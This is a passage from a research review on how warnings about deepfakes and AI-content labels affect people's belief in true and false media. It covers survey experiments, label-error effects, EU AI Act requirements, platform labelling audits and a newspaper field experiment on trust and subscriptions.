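| | Disagreed that the video was fake | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Agreed that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| The same deepfake with the warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Genuine Romney clip, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
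| The same clip with the warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

Warned viewers called the genuine Romney clip fake almost exactly as often as other warned viewers called a deepfake fake. The warning reduced the share of viewers who were undecided about the Romney clip by about five points and raised the share who called it fake by ten.

When asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, warned participants were 14.1 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer, "true". That drop is larger than the 10.4-point rise in people who called the clip fake, so some viewers seem to have discounted his words without concluding that they were computer-generated. When participants listed three facts about Romney in their own words, the share who described him as supporting abortion rights fell by only 3.1 points, presumably because few people bring up abortion unless asked.

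Several features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be elsewhere. The warning appeared directly above the clip, and people normally assume that a notice there refers to what is below it, as it usually does on social media. A news report about deepfakes read last month gives no such hint about the next video. In the experiment with the invented politician, more doubt was also partly justified, since half of the participants were watching a deepfake. Warned viewers of the deepfake averaged 0.1, close to the neutral answer that suits someone who can't tell and knows the odds are even. The Romney experiment is better evidence of harm, because every clip was genuine.

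Ternovski and colleagues list further limits. They recruited convenience samples online, and Romney, who had criticised Trump, was not a typical Republican. Their warning appeared seconds before the video, without the news source that would normally accompany it. They caution against concluding that all information about deepfakes has this effect, since they tested only the alarmed kind they considered typical of press coverage. In the first experiment, 4.9% of participants who saw the original without a warning dropped out, against 1.8% of the others. Even under the worst assumptions about what the dropouts would have answered, the main effects remained significant.

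### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

Hoes and colleagues tested messages closer to those people encounter in everyday life. On a mock version of Facebook, participants saw two posts containing a fact-check, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then used a four-point scale to rate the accuracy of three true statements and two that the researchers had made up.

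The researchers also tested alternatives designed to avoid these side effects. The alternative fact-checks focused on the false claim rather than the person or outlet that spread it. The alternative tips explained how to spot political bias instead of fake news. The alternative news coverage described the problem of misinformation but added that it is less common and less influential than many people think. The table gives the change in accuracy ratings compared with the control group, where "none" means no statistically significant change.

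| | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that names the source | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | none |
| Fact-check of the claim alone (alternative) | −0.37 | none | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on spotting fake news | −0.14 | none | none | none |
| Tips on spotting bias (alternative) | none | −0.10 | none | −0.16 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | none | −0.13 |
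| Coverage with context (alternative) | −0.27 | −0.13 | none | −0.14 |

The messages generally reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones, but their effects varied. Fact-checks helped the most, and in the United States they were the only messages that improved discernment. Tips on spotting fake news had little effect. Tips on spotting bias had the worst trade-off, because they made people in both the United States and Poland doubt true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones. In Poland, ordinary news coverage of misinformation made discernment worse.

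The cells marked "none" don't show which version works best, because the alternatives almost never differed significantly from the ordinary versions, and an effect that just misses significance in one country can just reach it in another. The differences between versions were subtle, and more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed them. None of the messages had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The sample there was much younger, with 9% of participants aged 55 or over compared with about a third in the other two countries, and Hoes and colleagues think younger people may already have had more practice with such messages.

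Coverage with added context, which told people that misinformation is "not widespread", reduced belief in true claims about as much as ordinary coverage did. If excessive distrust comes from overestimating how common fakes are, this context should have prevented the drop. Hoes and colleagues point out that their text gave no figures, so readers might still have pictured a great deal of misinformation. Nobody in this experiment got an actual base rate, which would let a reader adjust by the right amount.

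### Showing people what generative AI can do

Many warnings now show people how fakes are made. For *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues made two-minute YouTube-style explainer videos and tested them on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One video showed ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney producing a false news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another showed the same tools producing a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

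Neither video taught people how to recognise AI content, and neither improved discernment. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 after the video about false news, both barely above guessing. But participants who had seen that video were more likely to call both real and fake items fake. The odds rose by 16%, which would raise the share of people calling an item fake from 50% to about 54%. The potato-car video had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant, and the two videos did not differ significantly. In their comments, most viewers of the video about false news wrote that it had scared them.

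Of the newer experiments, this one is the most similar to the experiment with the invented politician. Its results point in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker. The significant result comes from a regression on individual answers, which appears to treat each participant's eight answers as if they came from different people. That tends to make chance differences look significant. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one bias score per person, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.117).

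Seeing synthetic videos can have a similar effect even without a warning about their dangers. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated videos to some of their 100 participants and human-made videos to others, then showed both groups human-made videos. Although the researchers told the first group which videos were AI-generated, these participants reported more doubt about the authentic videos that followed and less confidence in their own judgment.

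In an experiment that never mentioned fakes, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each of several speeches, and counted the comments that expressed a suspicion of fabrication. Participants who had first watched an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape, voiced suspicion about fabricated speeches 7.4 percentage points more often than the others, and about real speeches 6.3 points more often. The increase for real speeches is large compared with the overall rate of suspicion of real speeches, which ranged from about 5% for transcripts to 9% for audio.

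These results are consistent with the finding that a hidden surplus of fakes made people less suspicious. Participants in both later experiments knew they had just seen something synthetic, and this seems to have made them more suspicious of what came next. People who unknowingly sat through 16 fabricated speeches had no such reminder that content can be fake.

### Training that improved discernment

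Other researchers have tried to teach people which items to doubt. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons. The first lesson described flaws common in AI images, such as inconsistent lighting and impossible anatomy. The second added example pictures to the same text, and the third turned the search for flaws into a game. In the fourth, participants judged images and learned after each one whether they were right. The fifth explained how AI generates images. Participants then judged 15 images as real or fake.

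The best of the five lessons improved people's ability to identify deepfake images by 13 percentage points, though an average lesson would probably help less. Trust in real images held up. If people still recognise as many real images as before, the whole improvement is in discernment, which none of the general warnings increased.

Earlier lessons in detecting fakes had mixed results. Geissler and colleagues review experiments in which tips about deepfake images helped people spot fakes but also made them reject more real pictures. In another experiment, people who learned to look for flaws in synthetic faces improved reliably but still scored only slightly above chance. Barari and colleagues found that informational interventions and reminders about accuracy sometimes reduced the effects of deepfakes, but only modestly.

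A large gain in accuracy can also be misleading when most of the test items are fake. Groh and colleagues mention an experiment with 94 participants in which media-literacy training raised accuracy by 24 points. The materials were 25 deepfakes and 4 real videos. If each participant judged that mix, anyone who called every video fake would have scored 86%, so training that only made people more suspicious would also have raised accuracy.

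Inoculation, another approach, exposes people to a weak dose of a manipulation technique, often in a game, so that they recognise it later. Evidence conflicts on whether it also reduces belief in true information. Geissler and colleagues cite work in which neither a game nor a graphic did so, while Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that such games may make people doubt true news. Pfänder and Altay recommend that researchers always measure the effect on true items and separate discernment from response bias, which would settle many of these disputes.

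The main difference between the successful lessons and the failed warnings is that the lessons taught people how to judge individual items. The warning above the Romney clip and the Canadian videos told people that fakes exist and are convincing. That alone gives people a reason to think more items are fake, but no new way to tell which ones. The lessons on images taught people what to look for or let them practise with correct answers. The successful briefing by Guo and colleagues likewise described particular persuasion tactics to look for.

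Practice helps little unless people find out whether they were right. When Groh and colleagues told participants the answer after every speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per speech, or about 4 points over all 32. Their two later experiments on fabricated speeches gave no feedback, and accuracy did not improve. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn whether a video they believed was real.

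Lessons about visible flaws also go out of date and can then do harm. People who counted six fingers on Netanyahu's hand were applying the kind of tip found in these lessons, and it led them to reject a genuine press conference. Ternovski and colleagues suggest pointing people towards context, such as the source of a video, and that advice should stay useful for longer.

### Warnings about a particular fake

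In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants watched a deepfake video of a person and then answered questions about the person's guilt. Most of them relied on what the video showed, even when they had read beforehand that it was fake, including participants who said they believed the warning. The framing of the task may explain some of this, because people asked to judge someone's guilt after watching a video may assume they are supposed to take the video into account.

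*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study led by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they showed, even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Standard fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

If these results hold up, a vague warning can make some people discard what a politician really said, while a specific one can leave much of a fake's influence in place. The two findings come from different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. Both would follow if people form impressions from a video and separately keep track of whether it is authentic. In that case, an AI label on a fake would change what viewers say about the video more than what they think of the person in it.

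### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured the effect of a warning within minutes. The effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States had disappeared a week later, so both the harm and the benefit of a single warning may be short-lived.

Outside the experiments, people see more than one warning about deepfakes. In March 2021 Ternovski and colleagues searched for articles about deepfakes on the five most popular American news sites. They found 11,700, and about 62% of these contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". Many of the articles weren't really about deepfakes, but those that were focused mostly on the dangers. An effect that wears off in a week may never wear off if people see another warning every few days. None of the experiments reproduces this repeated exposure, and Ternovski and colleagues say it is still an open question how the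 amount of exposure matters and how quickly the effect fades.

Tulin and colleagues suspect that repeated warnings have already made people more distrustful, which would explain why even their control group leaned slightly towards "fake". But that lean was small enough to be chance, and one survey in 2023 can't show a change over time. In experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, participants surveyed before the 2020 election distrusted political video more than those surveyed afterwards. This suggests that distrust can subside once the event that prompted it has passed, though the experiments were too small to provide much evidence about such differences.

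### How far a survey resembles daily life

In many of these experiments, about half of the items were fake. The Canadian participants saw four genuine items and four false ones, and Hoes and colleagues used three true statements and two false. Researchers do this because including very few fakes would give them little data on how people handle them. But the same change in behaviour has a very different result outside the survey, as long as fakes are a small share of what people see.

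Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning that raised the share of viewers who called a deepfake fake by 11.2 percentage points, and the share who called a genuine Romney clip fake by 10.4. If these effects carried over to a feed of 100 videos, 10 of them fake, a warned viewer would reject about one more fake and nine more real videos than an unwarned viewer. The warning would increase the total number of correct judgments only if roughly 48% or more of the videos were fake. These estimates are rough because the two figures come from separate experiments with different politicians. Using the warning's larger effect on the original video of an invented politician would raise the threshold.

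For the American part of the experiment on fact-checks and news coverage, the same calculation produces more varied thresholds. A fact-check that names the source does more good than harm once about 23% of the claims people see are false. The threshold is about 33% for coverage with context and about 47% for ordinary coverage of misinformation. All three thresholds fall if believing a false claim does more harm than doubting a true one.

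People may also answer differently when fakes are rare. In the experiment that varied the share of fakes, participants who saw few mistook real speeches for fake ones more often than participants who saw many. A survey in which half the items are fake could therefore understate how many true items people reject when fakes are rare.

PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes an experiment with a more realistic mix of videos. The researchers showed 1,093 people in Britain either five authentic videos or four authentic videos and one deepfake, and tested whether people noticed the deepfake with and without a warning. According to the headline, their ability to spot deepfakes was limited even when they were warned.

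Being asked at all is a further difference. Few people scrolling through videos stop to grade each one as real or fake. In the experiment that asked only what came to mind, participants voiced suspicion about 32% of deepfake videos and 6% of real ones. When Groh and colleagues asked other participants directly, they called 72% of comparable deepfakes fake, along with 14% of the real videos. In the feed of 100 videos with 10 fakes, people answering the direct question would reject about 7 fakes and 13 real videos, and people left to themselves would voice doubts about 3 fakes and 5 real ones. In both cases, a little over a third of the suspicions would be correct. (The comparison is imperfect, because people may have doubts that they don't write down.)

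Surveys that ask people whether items are real therefore exaggerate both how many fakes people catch and how many true items they reject. A warning may matter most because it prompts people to ask themselves the same question about every item that follows.

Survey participants also lose nothing by marking an item "fake", and the survey gives them no second source to consult. In daily life, someone who doubts a video may look for confirmation, ask a friend or switch to an outlet they trust, any of which could correct a mistaken doubt or even leave them better informed. Experiments with the readers of a real newspaper can test whether doubt has such effects on what people read and pay for.

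## Experiments that label AI-generated content

General warnings about fakes tend to lower belief in true and false items alike. An AI label marks particular items, so in principle it could avoid this. The label means that someone used AI to make or alter the content, not that its claim is false. A newspaper can illustrate an accurate story with an AI image, and people also attach real photographs to invented stories. A label should therefore lower belief in a claim only if AI content is false more often than other content, or if the reader was relying on the image as evidence.

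In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) discussed labels for AI images with 18 people from the United States and the European Union in five focus groups. Most participants liked the idea, and one said that with labels "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Half of them thought they would view an image's content more negatively if it carried a label.

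### True and false claims with real and AI images

In April 2025 Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Each participant judged 24 mock social media posts that paired a claim with an image. Half of the claims were false and half of the images were AI-generated, with six posts for each combination. For example, a news photograph accompanied a true claim about an attempt to save ballots from arson, and another real photograph accompanied a false claim about a new species at Chernobyl. AI-generated images illustrated a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series and a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

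A control group saw no labels. Another group saw the words "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images. For the remaining participants, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts, so that some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one. Participants answered yes or no to whether each claim was true.

Half of the labelled posts and half of the unlabelled ones were false, so a label gave no clue to whether a claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels still helped by prompting people to think harder, and found no such benefit. Participants instead seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false.

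When labels were present, the probability that a participant correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image rose from 82.1% to 84.9%. The table gives approximate figures for each group and each kind of post, based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. These figures are for a typical participant and a typical post, and may be off by a percentage point or two.

| Share who believed the claim | No labels | All AI images labelled | A third of posts wrongly labelled |
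|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, real photo | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, real photo | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Accurate labels reduced belief in true claims with AI images by about 8 points and in false claims with AI images by about 4. They also raised belief in false claims with real photographs by about 4 points. These three changes were statistically significant when everyone who saw labels was compared with the control group, but the small rise in belief in true claims with real photographs was not.

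Labels moved belief from one set of posts to another without changing the total much. They did not significantly change response bias, whereas the general warnings mostly shifted it. Discernment was slightly worse with labels. People without labels believed 40% of true claims and 22% of false ones, a gap of 18 points, and accurate labels narrowed the gap to 15. The study's measure of sensitivity, d′, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. That drop is tiny and only just significant (p = 0.046), so the evidence that labels do overall harm is much weaker than the evidence that people misread them.

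Participants in every group believed fewer than half of the true claims. Their instructions were to identify posts containing false claims, and the true posts came from fact-checking sites, which favour stories that sound unlikely. One true claim was that Kim Jong Un had ridden a roller coaster with a British diplomat.

The survey showed the four kinds of post equally often, but a real feed would not. Suppose that out of 100 posts, 80 are true claims with real photographs, 10 are false claims with real photographs, and 5 true and 5 false claims have AI images. By the figures in the table, a reader who saw accurate labels would judge about 0.6 fewer of the 20 less common posts correctly. A rise of one percentage point in belief in the 80 ordinary posts would more than make up for that loss, and a fall of one point would more than double it. The survey was not precise enough to detect so small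 a change, so it can't settle whether labels help the average reader, though it shows clearly which mistakes they cause.

The largest harm also depends on true claims with AI images, which may be uncommon. The researchers could not find enough of them on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. If realistic AI images outside the survey mostly accompany false claims, it is sensible to treat the label as a warning sign. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think the current effect on news is probably minimal because most news agencies don't yet illustrate articles with realistic AI images. The harm would grow if more of them started to.

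### When labels are wrong or missing

Labeling errors cancelled the main benefit of labels, which was to reduce belief in false claims with AI images. In the group with errors, that belief was back at 16%, the same as without labels, because a third of the AI images had no label. But participants in this group were still more inclined than the control group to believe false claims with real photographs.

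If people in this group reacted to correct labels as people in the accurately labelled group did, they must have believed about 24% of the false claims whose AI images had no label, compared with 16% in the control group. On that assumption, an unlabelled AI image makes a false claim more convincing than it would be on a platform without labels. By the same rough calculation, labels reduce belief in false claims with AI images only if the platform labels more than about two-thirds of those images. The true threshold could be lower, since people who know that a platform misses most AI images may be less likely to take a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

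Even in the group where every label was correct, 67% of participants thought they had seen AI images without a label, and 49% thought they had seen real photographs wrongly labelled as AI. The questions may have prompted these suspicions. Yet 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. When asked which error was worse, 34% chose missing labels on AI images, 17% chose AI labels on real photographs, and nearly half thought them equally bad. People seem to worry more about believing a fake than about discarding something real. However, one focus group feared that labels on historic photographs could make people doubt the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

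People might find a wrong label hard to disregard if it changes how they see an image, and not only what they report about it. To test this, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people who looked at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces were labeled as AI-generated or human, and some of those labels were wrong. The measured brain responses were the same for real and AI faces but varied with the label. Wrong labels produced a larger response of a kind that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees, but did not change a marker of emotional engagement.

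Viewers who respond differently to wrong labels must have noticed some mismatch between face and label, although Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the faces gave no reliable clue to their origin. The researchers had picked AI faces that an online sample consistently recognised as AI. More convincing faces might give viewers no reason to doubt a wrong label.

### What the wording of a label changes

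Labels on text can also lower belief in true items. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi put AI labels on true and false news headlines written by people or by AI. The labels slightly reduced trust, even in headlines that were true or written by people, because participants assumed that AI had written the entire text. Unlike the image survey, the experiment did not show that people believed unlabelled items more. Li and Yang's similar experiment on articles found no significant effect of labels on perceived accuracy.

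Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels describing how an item was made with labels warning that it could mislead. According to the summary in LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both types reduced belief in misleading posts, but a notice of AI origin alone did little to change whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings that a post could mislead, alone or combined with the notice, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Every image in the experiment was both AI-generated and misleading, so it could not show how much harm a label does when the claim is true.

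A warning about harm gives readers the information they want, but a platform can attach one correctly only after judging whether the content misleads. That takes a fact-checker, whereas software can often detect AI origin from marks in the file. Platforms therefore have a strong practical reason to label AI origin, even though readers misinterpret such labels. Wording also matters. In an experiment by Epstein and colleagues, people correctly understood "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, but thought "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" meant that someone intended to mislead.

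### What unlabelled items gain

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described the implied truth effect in 2020. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate, apparently assuming these had passed a fact-check. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

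Some of the extra belief in unmarked headlines is justified. If 20 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 10 of them, only 10 of the remaining 90 are false, so readers should trust an unmarked headline more than before.

AI labels give people less reason to raise their trust in unlabelled posts, because most false claims with real photographs would not qualify for a label. In the image survey they gave no reason, since unlabelled posts were false exactly as often as labelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the increased belief in false claims with real photographs. Participants may have assumed that the platform labelled everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context.

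Expecting a mixture of human and AI content can lower trust by itself. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and attributed them to either humans or AI. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, the attribution to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect. Labels on some posts in a feed show that the feed is mixed, which may partly explain why they lower trust in the posts that carry them. If AI content became so ordinary that people expected it everywhere, this loss of trust might shrink. Höltervennhoff and colleagues likewise expect that a study like theirs could have different results in a few years.

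### A newsletter and a photograph that readers doubted

Doubts about an image can also affect whether people want more from a news outlet. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a University of Warwick working paper, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. They varied only the picture. Some readers saw the original agency photograph, with or without its credit line, and others saw a closely matched AI version, with or without a label naming the image generator DALL·E. Readers knew they could ask for the site's weekly newsletter afterwards. After deciding whether to ask for it, they had to say yes or no when asked whether the image was AI-generated.

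| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo without credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photo with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image without label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Demand for the newsletter hardly differed between the four pictures. The experiment could have detected an average effect of roughly 5.5 to 8 points, so it may have missed smaller ones. Adena and colleagues also divided readers by whether they had identified the picture's origin correctly. The AI image raised demand by about 10 points among readers who got the origin wrong and lowered it by about as much among those who got it right.

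These apparently opposite effects come largely from a single gap, because both comparisons set people who believed the picture was real against people who believed it was AI. Among readers who misidentified their picture, those shown the AI image thought it was real, and those shown the real photograph thought it was AI. Adena and colleagues' further analysis supports this reading. Once they grouped readers by what they believed, it made no systematic difference which picture they had seen. People who thought the picture was real wanted the newsletter more often, whether or not they were right, and rated the outlet as more accurate and trustworthy.

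It is harder to tell whether the belief caused the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the beliefs. Someone who already liked The Conversation may have been more willing to assume that its photograph was real. Adena and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of belief using the label on the AI image, the only random change that clearly shifted beliefs. By this method, believing that an image was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the outlet. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive. The method assumes that the label affected readers only by changing what they believed about the image, but at least one reader concluded from the label that AI had written the whole article.

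If the 10-point gap were entirely causal, an outlet with 47% of its readers doubting a genuine photograph would lose nearly 5 points of demand compared with one whose readers all believed it. The credit line reduced the share of doubters by about 4 points, which on the same assumption would recover less than half a point of demand. But the 47% probably overstates real suspicion, because readers could not answer "unsure" and a group that was purely guessing would say "AI" about half the time.

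The labels had surprisingly little effect. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the article on average, but almost half of those shown a labelled AI image later said it was not AI-generated. Readers who overlook a label can't use it to judge an image, but they also won't distrust a true story because of it.

### What the law requires and what platforms do

The European Union's AI Act has required labels for some AI content since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output, and those who use the systems must visibly disclose that deepfakes and certain AI text on matters of public interest are artificial. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers of systems already on the market by August had until 2 December to add the marks, and companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.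 The law doesn't require labels on content from before August, according to another firm, Reed Smith.

The grace period has ended, but the rules are not yet fully in operation. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Poland's AI enforcement office, the first national one in the EU, began work on 28 October. Officials are still drafting common technical standards for marking content and detecting the marks. A voluntary code of practice gives guidance on designing and placing labels, and the European Commission offers an optional EU icon to go with it.

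The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, an exemption that may cover much of what appears on social media. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so but does not strictly require it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* measured how often Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labeled deepfakes in August and September 2026. Three researchers examined 500 posts by hand. Among those found using keywords tied to systemic risks, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. Even the top of that range is well below the two-thirds coverage that, by the rough calculation from the image survey, labels would need to reduce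 belief in false claims with AI images.

The researchers also generated 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to the platforms that accepted each format. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Fifteen of the 17 files carried marks that standard tools could detect, so better marking by AI companies would not have prevented most of the labelling failures. Files from OpenAI's tools carried four kinds of detectable mark, yet neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled them.

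This test was easy because the researchers uploaded the files intact. Someone who wants to deceive people can take a screenshot, which discards a file's metadata, or use a tool that adds no marks. Posts the researchers found by searching AI-related keywords, whose creators often mentioned AI openly, were labeled much more often than deepfakes from the risk-related searches. Labels therefore appear more reliably on content from honest creators than on content meant to deceive.

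Coverage has improved, though. In a smaller test earlier in 2026, the publication Indicator found that Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different AI tools, so their results are only roughly comparable. Some labels are also hard to find, because 40% of AI labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. Readers in the newsletter experiment often missed a label directly below the picture, so few users are likely to look for one in the description.

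### Labels and origin records as certificates

In a market for lemons, a certificate protects honest producers if buyers notice it and fabricators can't easily get it. An AI label does almost the reverse. People trust labeled content less, so creators want to avoid the label, and fabricators can do so more easily than honest creators who follow the rules. In 13 experiments that LeeYouk describes, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Honest creators who use AI are therefore at a disadvantage to dishonest ones, and some may stop disclosing their use of AI or stop using it for legitimate work.

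LeeYouk explains the weakness with signalling theory, which separates signals that are hard to fake from those that anyone can use. Creators lose nothing by leaving a label off their own posts, so self-applied labels are reliable only if someone else punishes those who omit them. Fines under the AI Act could deter some companies from doing so, but would hardly deter an anonymous account outside the EU.

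Signed metadata about a file's origin, such as a C2PA record, fits the theory better because it can certify real photographs and is hard to forge. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" when such a record confirms that a video is authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend more such certification because their participants were already too inclined to reject true claims. It would also avoid stigmatizing legitimate AI content.

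Two practical problems limit the certification of genuine photographs for now. The first is that platforms may strip the certificates. In the platform audit, researchers downloaded their test files again and found that most of the original marks had gone, apart from hidden watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect. If platforms treat the records of genuine photographs in the same way, photographers will lose the certificate when they post the picture. The second problem is that readers misunderstand these records. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants confused the credibility of an image with the credibility of the record attached to it. That confusion would help a liar who uses a real, certified photograph out of context.

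The credit line in the newsletter experiment is the closest thing here to a test of certifying real photographs. It came from a known photo agency and appeared on a respected site, but 43% of readers still thought the photograph was AI-generated. A signed record would be harder to fake than a credit line, but not necessarily easier to notice.

More detailed disclosure might help readers who are willing to look at it. LeeYouk built a prototype feed in which creators can attach their source images, record why they used AI and mark the altered parts of a picture. Each creator's disclosures form a public history that is meant to work like a reputation. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images related to the conflict between the United States and Iran, viewers consulted the records, but thinking well of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed.

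LeeYouk also cites an experiment in which detailed notices about AI use in news led readers to check sources more often but trust the outlet less and subscribe less. The extra checking may leave readers better informed, but the lost income gives the outlet a reason to publish a shorter notice or none.

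## A field experiment with newspaper readers

An outlet can lose subscribers if it gives readers a detailed notice about AI in its own articles. General alarm about fakes might have the opposite effect, if worried readers go back to a newspaper they already trust. The economist Filipe Campante had this idea while reading about deepfakes before the 2024 election. He reasoned that if trustworthiness becomes scarce, "then it becomes very valuable" (quoted in *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, beSpacific's excerpt from a Nieman Lab article). He and three colleagues tested the idea with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. They reported the results in a working paper, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), and added to them in slides of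 the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026).

### Two quizzes

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors through a pop-up window to take a short quiz. The 17,199 people who took it received one of two versions at random. In the AI version, they saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated, and tried to identify the AI-generated ones. In the control version, they saw three pairs of real pictures and named the country where each was taken. Everyone then answered questions about misinformation, their trust in various outlets and what they would pay for a subscription. For about 6,000 participants, the researchers could also track visits to SZ's pages and subscription cancellations.

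People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the control group. Each question about AI had four possible answers (left, right, both or none), so random guessing would have scored 25%. Only about 2% of participants got all three pairs right, and 36% got none.

These readers learned, correctly, that they couldn't recognise AI pictures of this quality, but three pairs picked by researchers can't show how hard it is to spot a typical fake. The quiz changed only what readers believed about fakes, not how many were in circulation, so the experiment tests the effect of mistrust by itself. It also tests this effect on people who went back to their normal lives afterwards instead of rating more items in a survey.

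### Less trust, more visits

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, so most readers were already close to the maximum. The quiz also lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including SZ. The table shows trust on a scale from 0 to 3. ARD and ZDF are Germany's public broadcasters, and *Bild* is its main tabloid.

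| | Trust in the control group | Change after the AI quiz | Change as a share of the control group's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild* | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

Trust in SZ fell by a tiny amount, equivalent to one reader in fifty moving down one step on the scale. Outlets that readers already distrusted lost a larger share of the trust they had.

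Campante and colleagues reported a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 abstract and 0.05 in their 2026 slides. They don't explain the difference, but the two numbers probably describe different measures. Dividing each change by the spread of people's answers gives falls of 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations for single outlets and 0.09 for an index of all six. Combining the outlets evens out people's quirks about any one of them, so the index varies less and a similar drop is larger in standard deviations.

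Despite trusting SZ slightly less, people who had taken the AI quiz visited it more. Participants averaged 4.7 visits a day. In the first three days, the AI group made about 0.11 more visits a day than the control group, an increase of 2.5%, or one extra visit every nine days. The effect then faded, from 0.085 extra visits a day in days 1 to 5 to 0.063 in days 6 to 10, 0.051 in days 11 to 15 and 0.033 in days 16 to 20. Only the first of these four estimates is statistically significant. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for a publishers' trade association, describes the effect as lasting more than two weeks. The trend is consistent with this, but the later estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

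People in the AI group were also nearly a third less likely to cancel their subscriptions. After five months, about 97.1% of them still subscribed, compared with 95.9% of the control group. With roughly 3,100 people in each group, the difference is about 37 cancellations. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01), but 37 is a small number on which to base such a striking result. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra subscribers are worth €456,000 a year to SZ.

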